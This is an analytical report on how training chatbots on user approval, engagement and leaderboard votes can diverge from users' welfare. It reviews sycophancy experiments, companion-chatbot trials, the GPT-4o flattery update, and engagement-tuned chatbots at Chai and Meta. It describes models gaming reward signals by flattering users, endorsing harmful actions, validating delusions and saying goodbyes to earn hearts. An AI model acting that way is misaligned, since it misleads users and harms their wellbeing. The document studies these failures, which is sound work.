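Asking him every minute how he feels would avoid the problem of memory, but *Back to Kahneman* raises a deeper difficulty. To add up experienced utility, a researcher needs reports that capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and episodes that do not depend on the episodes around them. The conversation about the quarrel with the sister probably fails the second condition, because how answer B feels at breakfast the next day depends a great deal on whether the sister has called.

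People are also poor at predicting their own experience. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that people underestimate how much they will adapt to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. As an alternative to asking for preferences, Kahneman and Sugden consider the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each.

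People can err in either direction when they predict how a chatbot will affect them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and the improvement was larger than they had expected. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because a daily check-in from researchers felt caring, but on most days it was lower among those who had talked to the chatbot. A developer who relied on people's predictions would have underestimated the chatbot's benefit.

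### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the choice between answers A and B. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models, four proprietary and seven with public weights, endorse what a user did or plans to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

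The headline finding, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the article reports a rate 48% higher for the models. Its chart labels each model with the difference from 39%, so the 48% is probably in percentage points. That would make the models' average about 87%, more than double the human rate, whereas a relative increase of 48% would make it only 58%.

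On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, against 0% for humans. The human rate is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On the harmful actions, the models' endorsement rate was 47%. The rates for advice requests and harmful actions exclude answers that took no clear side, which were the majority. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful actions took a clear side, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one action in ten.

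Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit posts. Each read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or said they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an affirming or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

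| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral reply (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
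| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Affirmation made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, and they rated the affirming advice as better. A developer who collected any of the last four measures would score answer A above answer B. Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label reduced the effect on people's judgement of the conflict, although participants trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI. The effect was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective. Some participants described the affirming chatbot as "fair" or "honest", so asking users to rate honesty might not have revealed the problem.

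Most of these measures are opinions and intentions. The closest to behaviour are the letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. This analysis was exploratory, and writing an apology for an experiment is easier than delivering one to the person involved.

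The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore show a gap between affirmation and criticism, but not how much of it arises because affirmation makes people stubborn rather than because criticism makes them contrite. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, and a chatbot that lowered their confidence and led them to apologise did them some harm too.

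### What to compare a chatbot with

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which *Science* printed in July 2026. Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal link and called sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference." But he questioned the human baselines, objecting that highly rated comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, in which people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). He also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

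In their published response, Cheng and colleagues said that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. Users may treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. The researchers had compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict, and paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether friends and relatives would side with the user more or less often than strangers do.

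Meng's objection is a good one against the 49% figure. The woman's best friend might well give her answer A, and few people would call that a malfunction. A developer has to decide whether a chatbot should behave like a friend or like an arbitrator before saying that it agrees too much. The objection is much weaker against the three experiments, which compare two kinds of reply and need no human baseline. People who were told they were right were less willing to make peace, and that finding doesn't depend on which role the chatbot should have.

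The first experiment partly answers Meng's worry about lost empathy, because a warm reply could still tell people they were wrong. Warmth made no significant difference to how participants judged the conflict, so a developer could keep the kind tone and change the advice. However, participants preferred affirmation at either level of warmth, so the developer could still expect lower ratings.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

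A single conversation can't show whether people tire of a chatbot or become attached to it. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM study, addressed this with a new team at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people sometimes want a thing more while liking it less.

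The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to a language model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. A large positive setting made the model joke, claim to have feelings and show an interest in friendship, while a negative setting made it cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings, and each person talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

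The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones. Every measure runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendly versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended, average over the month | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

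The advantage in engagement shrank because engagement fell for the friendly versions and rose for the cold ones by similar amounts. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on first impressions overestimates how much people will later approve of friendliness. In this trial the friendly versions were still ahead after twenty sessions, so first impressions ranked the versions correctly but made the gap look nearly three times too large. An error of that size makes training favour friendliness far too strongly.

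People liked moderately friendly models most and became most attached to them, while the friendliest models put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about half as friendly as the most appealing version.

While the pleasure faded, sadness at the end of conversations grew, with a steeper rise for the friendly versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Early excitement fades in a healthy friendship too, but mutual understanding usually deepens, so this combination is a reasonable cause for concern.

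Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. But wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so 28% would have shown this pattern if the two were unrelated. Liking and wanting therefore moved together more often than not. The randomised comparison is stronger evidence. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, and for friendly conversations about personal matters the figure was one in 11.

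The evidence on wanting is also mostly self-reported. Participants had to talk to the model every weekday, so the trial could not show whether attachment makes people use a chatbot more. In the one test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. The 44% who did reported much more sadness than the rest. But the friendly versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones, partly because the coldest version also got many.

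After four weeks, the friendly versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or to loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects. People felt slightly better just after talking to a friendly version, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Memory of earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked the model.

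### More minutes with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

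On average, participants were slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable at the end of the month. It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Holidays or the season might explain both.

The differences between versions were small and mixed. At the same level of daily use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, by 0.03 to 0.11 points on four- or five-point scales. This advantage faded among heavy users. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their topics freely. Text conversations contained more emotional content than voice conversations, contrary to the common assumption that a more human-like chatbot engages people more deeply.

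Adjusting for daily use weakens the comparison, because the engaging voice itself led people to talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If longer use harms people, the adjustment removes part of the harm that the voice causes. A developer choosing a voice would want to know its total effect, including any effect of longer use.

Across all versions, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, saw others less, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Heavy use may have caused these problems, but the trial did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT. A marriage breaking down in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

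Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that 2,539 people joined the trial and 981 completed it. The results describe people who finished the month, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently. Most of the 981 used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes. The signs of harm were concentrated in about the heaviest tenth of users. The most common version in that group was the engaging voice with no set topic.

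An engagement signal based on minutes would have ranked that version first. It did better than text on some measures, and the trial does not show that it was bad for people on average. But the users who contributed most to its lead in minutes were also those whose well-being was most concerning.

Both trials lasted four weeks, so neither shows what happens over years. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, suggest that people may carry habits from talking to chatbots, such as expecting instant compliance, into their dealings with each other. They describe the experimental evidence so far as showing short-term effects on social judgement. A lasting change in manners is plausible, but detecting it would take a much longer study.

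### What Twitter users said they wanted

Social media companies have trained systems on engagement for longer than chatbot developers have, so researchers can compare what those systems select with what users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked questions about each one, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

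Users rated the tweets that Twitter picked only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. Among political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets Twitter picked expressed much more anger, and its picks in general contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, but it gave users very little more of what they said they wanted.

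Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and there were fewer tweets from political opponents. Asking people what they want therefore reduced hostility, but it may have made the timeline worse in another way for those who think citizens should hear from the other side. The analysis was exploratory, and the roughly twenty tweets available for each user may have included few civil ones from opponents.

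Participants also gave their opinions right after each tweet, so the survey measured what people say they want when asked, which may differ from what they would endorse a month later. The participants were online workers who were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how a person's engagement with something can differ from its benefit to them. In the model, each person has two decision-makers. System 1 reacts impulsively to the next item, while system 2 considers what is worth the time and knows that system 1 may take over. Each item has a separate value for each system, so a person can keep scrolling, or keep eating crisps, while wishing to stop.

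As a simplified chatbot example, suppose the first three replies in a conversation are worth 4 units each to system 2, later replies are worth nothing, and each reply takes time worth 1 unit. System 2 would stop after three replies, with a gain of 12 − 3 = 9. But the chatbot ends every reply with a teasing question, and from the third reply on, system 1 continues the conversation with probability p each time. This adds p/(1 − p) replies on average. If p = 0.5, that is one extra reply, so the average conversation has four replies and a gain of 8.

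A developer tries two changes. The first makes six replies useful instead of three, which gives seven replies on average and a gain of 24 − 7 = 17. The second makes the questions more teasing, raising p to 0.8, which also gives seven replies on average but a gain of only 12 − 7 = 5. Both changes raise the average conversation length from four replies to seven, but the first doubles the benefit to users and the second reduces it by more than a third.

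More detailed data might help. In this example, conversation lengths vary much more after the second change, because a few users take the bait many times in a row. Return visits might help too, because if p reached 0.95, the average conversation would leave the user 10 units worse off, and a user who foresaw this would stay away. However, Kleinberg and colleagues warn that even detailed measurements and experiments may leave the two cases hard to tell apart. Return visits also call for caution because, in Kirk's trial, the people who were saddest to stop were also the keenest to find AI companionship again.

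In the model, even a developer who sincerely wants to help users can go wrong just by assuming that people choose what is good for them. But the model also assumes a particular view of welfare, because it counts only system 2's values. A person who thoroughly enjoys an evening of silly videos counts as worse off if her reflective self disapproves. Many people would accept that judgment about gambling, but probably not about all such videos.

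### Scoring an answer after its consequences

*RLHS* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators judge advice only after seeing what happens when the user follows it. The method simulates these consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow. For example, a shopper asks whether a cheap laptop can edit video. A confident yes pleases him immediately, so ordinary feedback would reward it. With RLHS, the simulation continues until the laptop freezes, and the evaluator then marks the answer down.

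This training left users better off than training on immediate feedback, while their satisfaction stayed high, both in simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

The method should work best when the outcome is easy to predict and nobody disputes what counts as success, as with whether the laptop can edit video. In the quarrel, the simulation would have to predict whether the sister accepts an apology. If its builder believes that candour usually repairs family relationships, answer B will win, and the chatbot will have learned that belief from the simulation without any evidence of how real sisters respond.

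Real outcomes would be better evidence, but they are hard to collect. If 60% of women who read answer B were on good terms with their sisters a month later, compared with 40% of those who read answer A, a developer would need to follow up roughly a hundred women for each answer to detect the difference reliably. They could test broad policies this way, such as how often to criticise the user, but not every answer in a training set.

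### Whether later judgement is better judgement

The later verdict has one clear advantage, which is information. After a month the woman knows whether her sister forgave her.

But a later verdict also depends on memory. In the cold-water experiment, the people who chose to repeat the longer trial had already been through both, so they were endorsing it in hindsight, and they chose more discomfort. A hedonist would therefore trust a running record of how the month felt over the woman's opinion at the end of it. Someone who thinks that people's considered judgements matter more than their pleasure could accept the same data and reply that if she looks back on a painful month and is glad of it, the pain does not make her wrong.

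An AI's answer can also influence how the user later judges it. In Cheng's experiments, participants were more certain that they had been right after talking to the affirming chatbot. If that conviction lasts, a woman who followed answer A may be estranged from her sister a month later and still be grateful to the chatbot for taking her side. Her delayed endorsement would then repeat the mistake that the delay was meant to correct. It is unknown whether the conviction lasts, because participants answered right after a single conversation.

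Choosing a different date can also reverse the verdict, as it could with Edgeworth's hedonimeter. The woman may resent answer B after a day but be thankful for it after a month. Developers who follow up after a month will usually hear from people who kept using the product, just as researchers in the two four-week trials heard from participants who stayed to the end.

One way to limit these problems is to ask the woman at the start what would count as help. She might say that she wants to be on speaking terms by Christmas, or that she just needs to calm down tonight. The developer could then check the result against that aim, regardless of what she has come to believe since. This works well when people know what they want, but less well when someone arrives hoping to hear that she was right and would benefit most from a conversation that changed her aim.

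## Records from deployed chatbots, feeds and leaderboards

Companies watch what users do, such as whether they tap a thumbs-up, keep typing or come back the next day, and rarely ask them at the start of a conversation what would count as help. The resulting records cover millions of people using a product for their own reasons, and they show how companies behave when a metric is tied to growth or revenue. But the companies choose what to publish, and they often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change had which effect.

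### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, combined an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with better use of memory, fresher data and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

OpenAI reports that before release, its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than a few testers' unease and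 released the new version.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it also counted thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to collect thumbs-ups could pass it by giving either better answers or more flattering ones.

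OpenAI's explanation shifted slightly over the following week. The first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account attributed it to a combination of changes that together had weakened the main reward holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the sycophancy, and that memory made it worse in some cases. It did not report training the same model without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much that reward contributed.

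There may not be a single answer. Suppose flattering answers initially score 1 point lower than candid ones, and each of three changes raises their relative score by 0.4 points. With β = 3, a model that began equally likely to give either kind of answer would flatter about 5% of the time before the changes, 14% with any one of them, and 65% with all three. Someone testing the changes separately would see three modest increases. Removing any one from the final model would reduce flattery to 35%, so each could look like the main cause.

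OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to treat problems of personality or honesty as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. The first post also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to offer several default personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. Offering a choice of personalities reduces the need to merge people's preferences, but it helps less when someone picks the flattering one.

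The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a later New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had deliberately optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. The update was live for only a few days, so it probably can't account for most of these cases, and a list of cases can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot causes a crisis. But harm to 50 people among 500 million, however severe, would not noticeably change any average in an A/B test.

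### What developers say they aim for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product and eventually subscribe.

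That reasoning works best when users can tell whether the product helped them. Someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a birthday party will soon find out. The woman who quarrelled with her sister may return every evening because the chatbot keeps agreeing with her, and her visits would look the same in the usage data as those of someone it had helped. OpenAI also says in its post that if someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through and not give an answer. No usage metric could supply that standard, and many users would probably prefer an answer.

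Other developers have stated different aims. Meta's CharacterFlywheel team openly set out to raise engagement with its AI characters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also from Meta, gives its goal as utility, delight and trust, and treats heart reactions as a practical proxy for satisfaction. The chatbot-comparison site Arena, then called LMArena, said in a funding announcement (LMArena, 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models for users' preferences. Companies write such statements for customers, researchers or investors, and can sincerely hold several of these aims at once. The weights in the training reward would be better evidence of which aim takes priority when they conflict.

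### Training on live signals

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first detailed records of tuning a chatbot for engagement. It was published by Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers started with a 6-billion-parameter language model trained further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then left the chatbot unchanged and had it write four possible replies to each message, and a small reward model picked the one to send.

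The researchers tried three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a new one, and the third predicted both. The table compares the chatbot using each reward model with the same chatbot using none.

| Reaction predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies users asked to redo | Users returning on day 30 |
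|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The first reward model produced the longest conversations but increased retention the least. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably real. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide even for a company that wants users to return. It also depends on more than the quality of replies, since delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

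Star ratings were most useful for spotting bad replies. Users gave 84% of rated replies the maximum of four stars. Choosing replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, while choosing replies likely to get four made no clear difference. OpenAI similarly observes that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually means something went wrong.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether people were better off. People can return to a companion app because they enjoy it or because they have formed the kind of attachment found in Kirk's four-week trial. The write-up also has the placeholder "X%" where two results should be.

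Meta's experiment with heart reactions went further by changing the chatbot itself. Meta trained three versions, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on the predicted chance of a heart was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

Hearts became 9.7% more common with the lower weight and 28% more common with the higher one. Hearts are rare, so they rose from about 1,000 per million responses to about 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain. The developers calculate that it could be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%, but their calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user may send many. Scores on the separate helpfulness reward fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

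The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The share of responses containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. In some conversations, the version with the higher weight said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question.

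Chai and Meta each used a signal from users as a stand-in for satisfaction. Chai's first reward model favoured replies that kept people talking, while Meta's favoured replies that sounded like the end of a conversation. Meta's developers noticed the goodbyes by reading the conversations, so they limited the weight on hearts. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so that hearts could not make up for low helpfulness.

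### The longer record of video and news feeds

Recommendation feeds had these problems years before chatbots did. YouTube wanted to recommend videos that people would enjoy, and at first it mostly counted clicks. But a misleading title can get clicks from people who leave seconds later. In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time instead. Suppose 10% of the people shown one video click on it and watch for a minute, while 4% of those shown another click and watch for ten minutes. The first video ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by watch time, because it averages 0.4 minutes per showing against 0.1 for the first. In 2016 YouTube engineers described a ranking system trained to estimate roughly this average watch time per showing.

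Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube began using watch time in its recommendations. The company accepted the drop because it thought watch time was closer to what viewers valued. He also conceded that not all watch time is equal, since people stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time as "valued" only if the rating was four or five. Most people never see or answer these surveys, so the company trained a model to predict their answers. The prediction is still a proxy for what viewers value, and creators have a reason to find out what raises it.

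In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The company measured these interactions with a points total. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. With those weights, a post that starts a furious argument with ten substantial comments gets 300 points from the comments, while a holiday photo with 100 likes gets 100 points.

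In the documents, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage because it spread better. The newspaper also reported that Facebook made the change partly to reverse a decline in how much people posted and commented. Facebook replied that political division long predates its ranking and that any system can promote some objectionable posts. It did change the weights several times. In 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and in internal tests people then saw less misinformation and used the site about as much.

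These documents came from a whistleblower, so they are also a selection, though not the one Facebook would have made. They are still good evidence about the weights, which nobody outside the company could otherwise have seen. The angry reaction is a useful case because Facebook had counted it as a sign of meaningful interaction for years, and someone had to decide that it was not. Milli and colleagues' controlled comparison of Twitter timelines similarly found that users did not want the angry political posts that the ranking favoured.

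### When approval and use do track usefulness

These signals still have some value. People mostly stop using tools that don't work, and Meta's records give some support to the idea that reactions reflect more than a passing mood. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot. If the share of responses that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Meta's developers also found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, but hearts and safety tended to conflict.

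Hearts can identify satisfied users even if training a chatbot to earn more hearts isn't a good way to satisfy people. Hearts may be linked to retention only because contented people both leave hearts and stay. The most heavily trained version raised the share of responses with a heart by 0.028 percentage points, which would increase the odds of staying by roughly 0.02% even if hearts caused people to stay.

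Predicted hearts also worked well as a test of new models. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. A developer could use the score to block a release that people would like less. This is much less risky than training on the score, because the chatbot has had no chance to learn what earns it. The correlation shows that the score predicts hearts, but whether hearts measure usefulness depends on the task. For a programmer whose code either runs or fails, approval will usually match usefulness within minutes.

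User feedback also helped in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI included it in its monitoring after the release and recognised the problem within two days. Hundreds of millions of users will find faults that a few testers miss, provided somebody at the company reads their comments and doesn't just count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Public leaderboards are the plainest case of ranking AI by one metric. On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

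P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the same formula used for reward models, expressed in a different unit. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1. The fit corrects for the strength of opponents, whereas counting wins would favour models that had met weak ones. But the fit assumes that the votes are a fair sample, that chains of comparisons link all the models, and that strength is transitive, so if model A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. Where preferences don't fit a single scale, the result also depends on which opponents are in the pool, as in the Borda count.

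Arena's visitors choose the prompts, so the rating averages over whatever they happen to ask. They also judge mostly by reading. *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of human and AI judges, found that answers with factual errors got better marks than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It proposed rating several qualities separately, which made AI judges more accurate about facts but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

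In 2024 Arena's own researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate how an answer looks from what it contains. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* adds the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the fit, so the chance that A wins depends on the gap in ratings plus a weight times each difference in style. It divides the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens (pieces of text) matter when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens but hardly at all when they have 500 and 520.

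Length had a much larger effect than the other features. After Li and colleagues removed these effects, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

A later analysis by Arena also examined the effects of emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of about 100 points. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to "roast" them. Adjusting for tone moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 down the leaderboard and Claude 3.7 up.

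These corrections are reasonable, but they don't produce a neutral score. The analyses are observational, and a longer answer may win because it explains the reasoning, in which case the correction penalises something useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. A student revising for an exam, for example, may want the headings. Scale AI, which runs a rival leaderboard, also corrects for loading time, although a user might reasonably mark an answer down for being slow.

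### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 2 million Arena votes on 243 models. The researchers mainly objected that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience with it.

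Picking the best of several measured scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because the highest score is partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also simulated the effect, but their text gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20.

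Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the gain would shrink as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores agreed within their margins of error. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere.

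Luck alone could plausibly explain Arena's 11 points. With 3,000 votes, a rating is typically off by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good models would be rated about 13 points too high. To gain 100 points by picking the best of 10 versions, the versions would typically have to differ by about 65 points, far more than chance produces with that many votes.

But versions of a model can really differ in how much voters like them, and that part of the gain does not shrink with new votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, though the margins of error also overlapped slightly. Arena considers it good if testing helps developers find their best model. It is good only if the version voters like most is in fact the best one, and collecting more votes cannot show whether it is.

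According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for the LMArena leaderboard, and the ordinary version did significantly worse. The optimised version was presumably one of the cheerful models that did worse when Arena controlled for tone.

Singh and colleagues also found that the largest companies received far more of the data. Between January and March 2025, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Companies whose models appear in more contests get more prompts to train on. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate from 23.5%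 to 49.9% on a related test. As Arena objected, that test has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain with human voters could be quite different.

The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes another study, in which researchers at MIT and IBM could change the leader by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. However, the two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4, and a choice between near-equals will always be fragile. Two votes would not have lifted the much weaker models in 43rd and 45th place to the top.

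### Arena in late 2026

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. It also promised to mark models it had retired. Arena has since become a business that sells evaluations to AI developers, including companies it ranks, and to other firms. It raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation in January 2026, and has reported annualised revenue above $30 million from evaluations. The developers want to know what users prefer so that they can train for it. That gives them more reason to optimise for the votes, and it gives Arena a strong commercial reason to keep the votes credible.

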